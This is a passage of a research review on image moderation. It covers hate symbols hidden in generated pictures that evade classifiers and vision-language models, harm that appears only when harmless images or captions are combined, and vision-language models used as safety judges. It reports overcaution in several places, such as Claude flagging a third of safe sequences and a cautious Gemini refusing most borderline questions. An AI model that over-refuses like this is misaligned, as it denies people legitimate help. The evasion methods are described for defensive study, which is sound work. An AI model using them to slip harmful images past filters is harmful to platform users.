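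Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which looks for sexual content, blocked 3.0% of the 1,860 images. The researchers then ran six classifiers and nine VLMs on the 1,571 hateful ones. The best classifier flagged 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. The best VLM flagged 10.2% and 9.0%, even with step-by-step instructions to imagine blurring and shrinking the picture. The table compares some of the models on plain and hidden messages. Its last column gives the share of harmless pictures containing hidden digits that each model wrongly flagged.

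| Model | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Microsoft's multimodal API | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (VLM) | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 (VLM) | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0% |

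Omni flagged only one of the 23 slurs and one of the 39 symbols shown in plain view, so hiding explains almost none of its misses. Microsoft's classifier missed 22 of the 39 symbols in plain view, and lost nearly all its ability to detect them when they were hidden. GPT-4o's perfect score on messages in plain view means little, because the researchers had dropped any message that GPT-4o didn't classify as hateful.

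Q16's lead is also smaller than it looks, because it flagged 17% of the harmless pictures along with about 23% of all the hateful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The clearest evidence of a perception problem comes from asking the VLMs what the picture hid. Recognizing a digit takes no moral judgement, yet the best score on 260 pictures with hidden digits was 9.5%, from Gemini 2. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 87% to 95% of letters, digits and Chinese characters on a plain background, but only 3% to 5% of those hidden in realistic scenes. Ten human participants averaged 99% on the realistic scenes.

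### Why models follow the scene

Many of these models use CLIP or a similar network as their image encoder. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP gave similar vectors to pictures of the same scene, whatever message they hid, and that these vectors were closer to a description of the scene than to the text of the message. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe the obvious scene, and its training data contained few pictures with hidden messages.

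Still, some trace of the message survives in the encoder. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, trained simple classifiers on the internal values of the encoder in Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM. The classifiers scored up to 0.98 at telling pictures with hidden text from matched pictures without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were much worse at identifying the hidden character, scoring at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters. They did better when they used only the parts of the picture where the character lay.

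Blurring helps reveal a hidden letter by averaging out the fine texture that obscures it. In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and neighbouring pixels alternate between 60 and 180 inside the letter and between 80 and 200 outside it. The difference of 120 between neighbours hides the average difference of 20 between the letter and its surroundings. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of those around it, which removes the texture and leaves a brightness of about 120 inside the letter and 140 outside. Histogram equalization, which spreads brightness values over the full range, then widens the gap. Shrinking the image works much like blurring, because each new pixel averages many old ones.

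Qu and colleagues found that blurring and then equalizing images raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These rates cover only hateful images, so they don't measure how often the models flag harmless ones.

Blurring probably accounts for most of the improvement in reading hidden messages. Peng and colleagues found that it helped at every strength they tried, while a method that only raised contrast made reading slightly worse. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 3,000 pictures with hidden shapes and got 34.8% right after blurring alone, compared with 29.5% when they also equalized the blurred picture.

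### Adaptive View Retrieval

No single filter suits every picture, because a blur strong enough to reveal a large word can erase the thin lines of a symbol. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, therefore built a system, Adaptive View Retrieval, that learns which filtered versions to rely on for each picture. It works as follows:

1. A program makes seven views of the picture: the original, a high-contrast version, one that traces and joins edges, a heavily blurred one, and three that separate foreground from background.
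2. The program makes the same seven views of every entry in a library of known messages, which contains slurs, hate symbols and harmless digits.
3. CLIP turns each view into a vector. A small trained network for each kind of view then adjusts the vector and scales it to length 1.
4. Another network, called the gate, uses CLIP's seven vectors for the picture to give each view a weight. The weights add up to 1.
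5. The system compares the picture with each library entry, view by view, and retrieves the entry with the highest score.
6. A separate network reads the weighted sum of the picture's adjusted vectors and decides whether the picture is harmful.

The score of library entry j for picture x is:

S_j(x) = τ × Σ_k α_k(x) × (z_x^(k) · z_j^(k))

Here α_k(x) is the weight of view k, z_x^(k) and z_j^(k) are the vectors of the picture and the library entry in that view, and τ is a learned scaling factor. Because the vectors have length 1, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity.

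Suppose there are only two views. In the original view, a picture has a similarity of 0.2 to a swastika and 0.4 to the digit 5. In the blurred view, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3. If the gate puts all its weight on the original, the digit wins by 0.4 to 0.2. If it gives the original 0.2 and the blurred view 0.8, the swastika scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the digit 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.32. (The factor τ multiplies both scores equally, so it doesn't change the winner.)

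Chen and Soydaner trained and tested the system on the Hateful Illusion pictures, with the digit pictures as the harmless class.

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed filters, no training | About 60% at most |
| Trained retrieval, original view only | 79.5% |
| Seven views with equal weights | 89.1% |
| Seven views with learned weights | 93.2% |

The 93.2% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the 4.1-point lead over equal weights is uncertain. Most of the gain seems to come simply from using several views. The full system caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones.

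The harmless pictures in Chen and Soydaner's test all hid digits, so a network could do well by learning that digits are safe and everything else is hateful. The test contained no hidden harmless words and no ordinary photographs that hide nothing, although such photographs make up nearly all the pictures a real service receives. Chen and Soydaner report 41 misses and 17 false alarms among 1,170 test images, which implies about 990 hateful pictures and 180 harmless ones. A 15% test share of this dataset is far too small to contain 990 hateful pictures, so the count probably pools the three runs, with about 60 harmless pictures in each.

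Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that the system also performs worse on families of symbols that were absent from training. The researchers kept test messages out of training, but the dataset's 39 symbol pictures show only 18 symbols, so the system may have trained on one drawing of a swastika and been tested on another.

They argue that an operator could add a new symbol to the library without retraining the system. The system could then name the symbol, but the network that judges harm doesn't use the retrieved entry, so it might still treat the symbol as harmless. An operator could instead label each library entry as harmful or harmless, but then every wrong match could produce a wrong verdict.

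### HC-Bench and zooming out

A simpler remedy is to shrink the picture before giving it to a VLM. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested this on HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. None of 11 VLMs recognized more than 5.4% of either kind when asked directly. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast, or giving them worked examples, made almost no difference. Shrinking the pictures beforehand to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the scores to between 91% and 100%.

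Later tests produced much lower scores. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 84 of the pictures at several reduced sizes, and it identified at most 30% of the hidden objects and 57% of the hidden text. Peng and colleagues showed the 56 text pictures to two people and let them squint, and on average they recovered the text in 35.7% of the pictures. These results make it doubtful that models could read over 90% of the same pictures unaided.

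The scoring method may have raised the models' results. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, a model that failed the direct question got a second question that included the correct answer as a hint. Every picture hid something, so agreeing was never wrong. This can't be the full explanation, because the same hints raised scores on full-size pictures to 10.7% at most.

Chen and Soydaner report 98.2% accuracy on HC-Bench for their seven views with a small VLM, but they counted a picture as correct if any one view gave the right answer. A working filter has to give a single answer. When Liu and colleagues tried seven similar views on hidden shapes, at least one view was right for 45.1% of the pictures, but a vote among the seven was right for only 19.4%. Their version had no library or learned weights, so it doesn't test the full system.

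### Vision-language models in late 2026

The most realistic test so far uses pictures that people uploaded. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The images contained hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans, often to advertise something illicit. The score in the table measures how closely a model's transcription matches the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match.

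| Reader | Original picture | Shrunk to one-eighth | Shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after special training | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 |
| People | 98.6 | – | – |

The paper describes the pictures as real model failures, so they are probably harder than a random sample of hidden text. But the gap between people and untrained models is very large, and shrinking the pictures closes only part of it. Shrinking helped the Qwen models and Gemini, made no difference for GPT-6 Astra, and halved Claude's score at the smallest size. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than one about 26 times its size, so scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

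Giving a model several views of an image can work better than shrinking alone. Tu and colleagues supplied blurred and shrunken versions along with the original, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on realistic scenes from 3.8% to 77.2%. Asking the same model to reason step by step without the extra views left its accuracy at 3.9%. *VACoT* (2025) instead trained a VLM to call image-editing tools while answering, and reports strong results on difficult text that leading models failed to read without such edits.

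With the special training in the table, the model no longer needs extra views once it is in use. During training, an unchanged copy of the model, called the teacher, received the original picture, a shrunken copy and the correct text. The model being trained received only the original picture and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text. Training only the language part of the model brought the score to 29.3, while training only the image encoder brought it to 71.1. Similarly, Qu and colleagues' best classifier reached 93.8% accuracy when training also changed CLIP, but 63.7% when CLIP stayed fixed. Both results suggest that much of the problem lies in the image encoder.

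Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network, ControlTrace, to reconstruct the hidden layout, which a VLM then reads. This method recognized 60.2% of hidden shapes, compared with 33.3% for their version of Tu and colleagues' method, and added only about 5% to the processing time. But its accuracy depends on how the picture was made. On pictures from one unfamiliar generator setup, it fell to 4.8%, compared with 22.6% for the blurred views.

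In most of these tests, researchers told the model that something was hidden, which a moderator can't know in advance. When Liu and colleagues allowed the answer "none", recognition of the faintest shapes fell to 36.3% for ControlTrace and to under 4% for the methods based on filtered views. ControlTrace also falsely reported hidden objects in 5.3% of 10,000 ordinary photographs. At that rate, a service checking a million ordinary photographs would get about 53,000 false reports and would still have to judge whether each reported object was harmful.

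## Harm that appears only when images or words are combined

Some harm appears only when a viewer combines images or words that each look harmless alone. Lv and colleagues give the example of three pictures showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Together, they suggest a suicide by overdose.

Combined harm takes three forms:

- Objects within one picture. Two harmless things become threatening or insulting when they appear side by side.
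- Several pictures in sequence. The viewer links them into a story that none of them shows.
- A picture with words. The text may be printed over the picture, as in a meme, or accompany it as a caption or question.

A filter that scores each part separately can't handle such material reliably, however good its scores are. Take two pictures, of a funeral and a wedding, and two captions:

| | "Congratulations!" | "My condolences" |
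|---|---|---|
| Funeral | Insulting | Fine |
| Wedding | Fine | Insulting |

Suppose the filter gives each picture and caption a fixed score and blocks any pair whose total exceeds a threshold t. To block both insults, it needs funeral + congratulations > t and wedding + condolences > t, so the four scores must add up to more than 2t. To pass both harmless pairs, it needs funeral + condolences ≤ t and wedding + congratulations ≤ t, so the same four scores must add up to at most 2t. No set of scores can meet both requirements. Using the higher score instead of the sum also fails, because whichever part pushes an insult over the threshold also pushes a harmless pair over it. The filter therefore has to evaluate the picture and caption together.

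### Elements merged into one picture

Most evidence about objects combined within one picture concerns generators rather than detectors. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 multimodal models, some of which can merge two reference pictures into a new one. The benchmark uses different kinds of request to seek the same harmful results, so its tasks are comparable. The table shows how often two commercial models produced an unsafe picture.

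| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Merge two harmless pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

Merging was the riskiest task for GPT-5 but the least risky for Gemini, so merging isn't always more dangerous than an ordinary text request. Three open models produced unsafe pictures in 26% to 29% of merging tasks, compared with 43% to 60% when working from text, possibly because they were bad at merging. Three VLMs judged the pictures, and on a sample their average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of three human annotators.

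These results mainly show the weakness of checking only what the user uploads. Both reference pictures can pass even when the merged picture is openly harmful, though an ordinary check on the output could still catch it. Erasing a subject from the generator is a poor remedy because each subject is harmless alone.

### Harmless pictures in sequence

When harm is spread over several pictures, no single picture shows it. Lv and colleagues built a dataset of 1,434 unsafe sequences in seven categories, including self-harm, extremism and financial crime. Image generators made most of the pictures, and the rest came from two existing benchmarks for multi-image reasoning. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether each picture was harmless alone and whether the sequence was harmful. The researchers accepted a label automatically only if all three models agreed. The models' labels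 often differed, so the researchers recruited four PhD-level annotators, two of whom reviewed each sequence. They then added an equal number of safe sequences and set aside 287 of each kind as a test set of 574.

Commercial moderation services take one image at a time, so the researchers joined each sequence into a single picture to test them. They tested the VLMs on both the joined pictures and the original sequences.

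| Model | Pictures | Unsafe sequences caught | Safe sequences accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni | Joined | 16.4% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 5.6% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 75.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Joined | 58.5% | 89.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 86.1% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Joined | 71.4% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
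| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate | 94.1% | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Joined | 64.1% | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| MiShield-8B | Separate | 92.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| MiShield-8B | Joined | 70.0% | 96.9% | 83.4% |

OpenAI's service caught 16.4% of the unsafe sequences with the pictures joined, and it would probably have caught more with the pictures separate. GPT-5.4 caught 17 percentage points fewer sequences when the pictures were joined. If joining them lowered the rate for OpenAI's service by as much, it would still have caught only about a third of the sequences with separate pictures. Some of the harm may also fall outside the service's categories, since 29% of the unsafe sequences concern regulated goods or financial crime. Llama Guard 4 received the pictures separately and caught only 16 of 287 unsafe sequences.

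Joining the pictures made GPT-5.4 worse on both safe and unsafe sequences, so it lost some of its ability to tell them apart. For Claude, joining acted mostly like a higher threshold for flagging a sequence as unsafe. Claude caught far fewer unsafe sequences but accepted many more safe ones, and its accuracy fell by only three points.

The three leading VLMs helped label the data, and wherever all three agreed, their label became the correct answer. This should favor them in testing, yet Claude wrongly flagged 94 of the 287 safe sequences. Either the annotators had overruled Claude's label on many of these, or Claude labeled them differently during testing.

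### How MiShield learns to connect pictures

To build MiShield, Lv and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, and trained it on 2,294 sequences, half of them unsafe. For each one, a more capable "teacher" model wrote an analysis for MiShield to imitate:

1. The teacher names three to five entities in each picture, such as objects, people, gestures or emotions.
2. It relates entities in different pictures to one another.
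3. It concludes what the whole sequence implies and whether that is safe.
4. It compresses the analysis into three sentences, dropping details and connections that don't support the conclusion.

Training minimizes this quantity, averaged over the sequences:

−log π(r, y | pictures, instruction)

Here r is the three-sentence analysis, y is the label, and π is the probability that MiShield assigns to that exact output. MiShield generates the analysis before the label.

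It is unclear how much the reasoning helps. Accuracy was 91.1% with the full reasoning, 88.0% without the sentence naming the entities, 90.1% without the sentence relating them, and 90.4% without the conclusion. But the paper describes this experiment as using a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, for which it elsewhere reports 87.6% with the full reasoning. If the experiment did use that model, every shortened version was more accurate than the full one.

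MiShield's score of 91.1% is also partly due to the test, because the researchers built the test sequences in the same way as the training sequences. MiShield could therefore learn patterns specific to particular image generators and annotators as well as the harm itself. When the researchers tested on categories of harm that they had kept out of training, MiShield scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.7%. A two-point lead could easily be due to chance, even with 574 sequences. On single images, MiShield performed about as well as the leading VLMs.

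Four people also reviewed MiShield's output for 200 test sequences. They agreed with 88.0% of its labels and found 84.5% of its explanations reasonable. They could see MiShield's label and explanation as they judged each sequence, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Pictures with words

In 2024, filters struggled with text inside generated pictures. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, found that nine generators combined harmless pictures and harmless text into something unsafe in 7% to 69% of cases. Generators that spelled better tended to do so more often. OpenAI's moderation service classified 80.3% of prompts in the hate category correctly, but passing every prompt would have scored 80.0%, because four in five were safe. On the pictures in that category, the image filter Q16 scored 65.0%, against 59.9% for passing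 everything. The picture results are rough because the reference labels came from GPT-4o, which matched human labels on only 74.3% of a sample.

Words and pictures can produce harm together in several ways. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, describe five:

- A word changes its meaning beside a picture, as when "odd clothing" accompanies a photograph of ethnic dress.
- Ordinary behavior becomes offensive in its setting, such as telling jokes at a funeral.
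- A symbol stands for an insult, such as a clown used to express contempt.
- The pair hints at what someone intends to do.
- The viewer needs cultural knowledge, for example that some cultures associate chrysanthemums with mourning, so that they are an insult at a wedding.

Most models found the cases that depend on setting easiest, and those that depend on symbols or cultural knowledge hardest.

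Cui and colleagues' detector, ShieldVLM, classified 89% of posts correctly, compared with 50% for OpenAI's moderation service, which labeled nearly every post safe. An image generator made many of the unsafe pictures in ShieldVLM's training data, while the safe posts used photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Part of ShieldVLM's accuracy may therefore come from telling generated pictures from photographs rather than from recognizing harm.

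When Cui and colleagues trained ShieldVLM to give only a verdict, without reasoning, its average accuracy on combined harm barely fell, from 85.0% to 84.2%. On outside data with explicit harm, it fell more, from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suggest that the model had learned superficial patterns in their data.

### Understanding each part but not the whole

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) avoided this shortcut by using only real photographs. The Apple study, published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, tested 17 VLMs on 8,187 image-text pairs. People labeled the picture, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers content that mentions a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a history question about genocide.

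Three labels, each with three possible values, allow 27 patterns, of which 17 occurred. The researchers published accuracy by pattern for five of the models. Accuracy was about 90% or higher when the picture, text and pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when the picture and text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe.

The lower range is based on few examples. The paper reports 126 pairs of annotator judgments for that pattern, and three annotators produce three pairs per item, so the pattern probably has about 42 items. At that size, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The gap from 90% is too large to be due to chance, but differences between models within the lower range may be due to chance.

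Palaskar and colleagues also asked models to label the picture alone and the text alone. In 34% of the errors on picture-text pairs, the model had labeled both parts correctly. Better recognition of objects or words would not by itself fix these errors. But the 34% covers every kind of mistake, including calling a safe pair borderline, so it doesn't measure how often models miss harm that appears only in the combination.

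Telling models to analyze the picture, then the text, then the combination helped only the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4, while Gemini 2.5's fell slightly, from 65.3 to 64.3. Human annotators scored 91.0, but this is a little high because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in the study.

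A newer test suggests that leading models have improved. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) printed text over generated pictures to make 659 harmful images. They made 971 harmless ones by putting friendly text on the same kinds of pictures, and often on the same ones. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful images and the F1 for harmless ones. The last column is for Hateful Memes, a collection from Facebook.

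| Model | New test, direct question | New test, describing each part first | Hateful Memes, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 71.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 71.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 67.0 | 63.1 |

Describing the parts first raised the open models' scores on the new test by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's score. The largest open model did worst of all on the direct question, so size alone didn't help. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower on Hateful Memes because many of those memes require knowledge of politics or old television programs. Saha and colleagues had chosen images whose harm a viewer could work out without such knowledge.

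The open models' explanations show that they usually describe the picture and the text correctly but often miss why the combination is harmful. In one example, a picture shows banknotes coming out of a machine under the words "look like a million bucks". The model described the machine and explained the idiom correctly, but didn't connect them to counterfeiting and called the image harmless. In a sample of 96 images, the models described the picture and the text adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but identified the reason for the harm in only 52% to 76% of cases. These percentages are approximate because another language model graded the explanations.

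A stricter test uses pairs of images, one harmful and one not, that differ only in the text or only in the picture. As with the policy shift score, a model must judge both correctly, so random guessing would average 25%. The best result was 35% for the new images and 25% for Hateful Memes. In almost every setting, models gave both images the same verdict more than half the time.

### Training that carries over to other memes

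Ordinary training on labels improves scores without teaching models a general ability to recognize combined harm. Saha and colleagues trained an existing meme classifier, ProCap, on memes about COVID-19. It scored 80.8 on other memes from that collection but only 49.8 on political memes and 47.3 on Hateful Memes. Their own method, CHIL, also rewards the model's reasoning:

reward = outcome + λ × c × reasoning score

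The outcome is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A second language model scores the reasoning, for example on whether it uses both the picture and the text. The factor c is 1 when the verdict is correct and smaller when it is wrong, so a fluent explanation can't make up for a wrong verdict. In a hypothetical case with λ at 0.5 and a reasoning score of 0.8, a correct verdict gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, while a wrong verdict with c at 0.2 gets −1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.92.

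With three of the four training sets, CHIL did better than training on labels alone in all 27 tests on unfamiliar collections, but by only 2.5 points on average. With the fourth, Hateful Memes, it did worse in seven of nine tests, possibly because that collection's labels are inconsistent. The model that scores CHIL's reasoning receives the printed text and the explanation but not the picture, so it can't penalize a plausible description of something the picture doesn't show.

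### Finding harm in innocent pictures

A model trained to look for implied stories may also find them where there are none. A photograph of white powder beside a phone number could be an advertisement for drugs, but classifying it as one requires assuming that the powder is cocaine and that the number belongs to a dealer. A detector that relied on those assumptions would wrongly flag a bakery's advertisement for flour.

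Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs*, automated this kind of reasoning. A VLM lists ideas related to the picture and, separately, ideas related to the text, then ideas related to those. The system then looks for a harmful pair with one idea from each side. In their tests, each idea could lead to six others in each of four rounds, so one starting idea can grow into 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 ideas on each side, or about 2.4 million possible pairs. With so many pairs, the system could probably find something harmful in many innocent advertisements.

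The system also grades how well hidden the harm is:

covertness = 1 − (p_picture × p_text)

Here p_picture and p_text are the probabilities of the chains of association that lead to the harmful pair. If the chain from flour to cocaine has a probability of 0.2 and the chain from the phone number to a dealer has a probability of 0.1, the covertness is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98. A far-fetched reading of an innocent picture would also score close to 1, so a high score can mean either well-hidden harm or imagined harm. Wu and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure confidence. Their dataset of 2,122 image-text pairs can't be used to test how often innocent pairs score high, because every pair is harmful.

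Other studies did include harmless material. Their tests differ too much to compare results between them, but the table rows within each test show how catching more harm relates to false alarms.

| Test | Model | Harmful cases caught or handled safely | Innocent cases flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with pictures | ShieldVLM | 81% | 3% |
| Picture sequences | GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| | MiShield | 92% | 10% |
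| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| Questions about pictures | Gemini 1.5, told to be helpful | 54% | 5% |
| | Gemini 1.5, told to be harmless | 91% | 35% |
| Questions about pictures, two benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, small fine-tuning | 70% | 7% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, costlier training | 61% | 42% |

ShieldVLM's published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 of 210 safe posts. Its safe training examples were everyday photographs with matching text. If the 210 posts were similar, they contained little that could be mistaken for harm.

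The Gemini rows come from Palaskar and colleagues, who measured whether the model refused to answer rather than whether it labeled the pair correctly. Changing the instruction changed how cautious Gemini was but did not make it much better at telling harmful questions from innocent ones. Its balanced accuracy on safe and unsafe pairs was 78% with one instruction and 75% with the other. The cautious instruction had its worst effect on borderline questions. Gemini refused 62.4% of them, compared with 10.4% under the helpful instruction.

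The last two rows show that a model can become safer without refusing so many harmless requests. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 photographs. Each photograph appeared once with a harmless question and once with a question that was harmful only when combined with that photograph. The share of safe answers on a benchmark of combined harm rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while the model refused 7.0% of harmless requests from another benchmark. A much more resource-intensive method gave 61.1% safe answers and refused 42.3% of the harmless requests.

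The paired questions may explain the low refusal rate, because the model couldn't learn to refuse whenever a certain kind of picture appeared. But the more resource-intensive method was meant to address more than combined harm, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords. The paper's main finding is that someone with access to a model's internal values can undo much of such safety training, so a high score doesn't show that the protection will last.

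Showing models worked examples can also make their answers safer without making them refuse everything. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations*, found that this raised three older VLMs' share of safe answers from 51–59% to 71–81% and their share of useful answers from 77–92% to 92–98%. But all the test questions carried a hidden risk, so the results don't show how the models would respond to harmless ones.

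False alarms matter more in use than in a balanced test, because most posts are innocent. Suppose 1,000 of every million picture sequences on a social network are harmful. At its measured rates, MiShield would catch 920 of them and wrongly flag about 97,500 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because the test includes safe sequences meant to check whether models invent harmful stories, and most holiday albums contain less that could suggest such a story.

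Lv and colleagues' published errors also show that it can be hard to say what counts as a false alarm. MiShield flagged a meat market followed by anatomical models as a trade in human organs, although the dataset labelled the sequence "safe". It passed a butcher's counter followed by men in lab coats examining mannequins, which the dataset labelled "unsafe" because the sequence supposedly implied human butchery. It also classified star-shaped tablets, a plastic bag and a scale as someone packing sweets, whereas the dataset classed the tablets as drugs. Reasonable people could agree with MiShield's classification in either of the last two cases, which would mean that the label read too much into the images.

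## Vision-language models as judges, and the human labels behind them

Disputed labels affect every accuracy score, because a test counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the label. They matter even more for VLM judges, which researchers use both to filter pictures and to measure how often other filters fail.

### From a written rule to a verdict

To get a verdict from a VLM judge, an operator needs a written rule, a way to turn the model's answer into a score, and a threshold.

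The simplest method is to ask the model directly for a score. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a number from 0 to 1 and a brief reason. Their criterion for each kind of harm described borderline cases as well as clear ones, so that a partial match got a middling score. They used 0.7 as the threshold.

Another way is to ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probability the model gives to each answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, used this formula:

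score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. A threshold of 0.5 can misclassify pictures because models are biased towards certain answers whatever the picture shows. When asked whether a picture showed injuries severe enough to mean imminent death, InternVL2-76B, an open VLM, scored below 0.5 on many pictures that did show them.

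Wang and colleagues therefore ask the same question without the picture and compare the two scores. Suppose the score without the picture is 0.1. Their method immediately answers "yes" if the picture raises the score by more than 0.72, or "no" if it lowers the score by more than 0.03. A rise to 0.375 falls between these thresholds, so the method runs further checks.

One of these checks removes the main object from the picture. A model may wrongly answer that an animal's throat is slit because there is blood on the ground. If the score hardly changes when the animal is removed, the score came from the background. In cases that remain unclear, the model reasons in words before answering. InternVL2-8B, a smaller model, was 87.4% accurate with the corrected scores and 66.6% accurate without them.

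Generating a written explanation takes time, so operators may want one only for some images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact judge that returns only a label when speed matters and adds an explanation on request.

### Splitting a vague rule into questions

GPT-4V's F1 on UnsafeBench varied by ten points depending on how the instruction was worded, so a judge can do badly because its rule is vague. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate each rule for objectivity and rewrite it until it scored at least 9 out of 10. One rule forbade people in swimwear from spreading their legs "in a suggestive way". The rewritten rule forbade an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs, and accuracy rose from 74% to 98% on about 100 test pictures.

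Their method then splits each rule into conditions. A rule against fatal injuries becomes three questions:

1. Does the picture show people or animals?
2. Does a body have visible, bloody injuries?
3. Do the injuries seem to mean imminent death?

The picture breaks the rule only if all three answers are "yes". To save time, CLIP first discards rules unrelated to the picture. This step removed 67% of the checks and kept 96.6% of the rules that the pictures broke. With the full method, InternVL2-76B classified 94.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 85.5% when it received all the rules at once.

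Splitting a rule into separate yes-or-no questions can cause a model to miss violations, because one wrong "no" clears the picture. If a model answers each of three questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it catches only about 86% of violations (0.95³).

A rule that is easier to apply can also be worse. A diver doing the splits breaks the 90-degree rule, while a suggestive pose with the legs together passes. Another rewritten rule forbids any picture of two people touching while lying on a bed, which would include a parent with a sleeping child. The test couldn't reveal these problems, because the researchers generated the pictures to match or narrowly avoid the rewritten rules.

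Real policies also contain exceptions. For example, a platform may restrict graphic injuries posted for shock but allow them in medical teaching. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 simple rules and tested ten VLMs on 2,166 image-text cases. The table compares the best model on each task with two trained people, who did part of the test. The last row shows accuracy, and the other rows show macro-F1.

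| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how rules affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Decide whether there is enough information | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Give a verdict once the context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Give the right verdict for a case in every context | 35.4 | 84.2 |

LlavaGuard scored highest at recognizing forbidden content (83.7) but scored only 4.7 at working out how rules affect one another. It may therefore recognize a wound but misapply the medical exception.

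A judge that could recognize missing information would be especially useful for implicit harm, since it could pass a possibly nonconsensual picture to someone with access to more evidence. Giving judges the rules already split up did little to help them recognize when information was missing. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 did 3.8 points worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models decide too readily. GPT-5.4 was right in only 10.6% of the cases where the text, the picture and the pair were all insufficient for a verdict. But it was also right in only 16.2% of the cases where each of the three was sufficient, so overconfidence can't fully explain its errors.

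### ImageGuard

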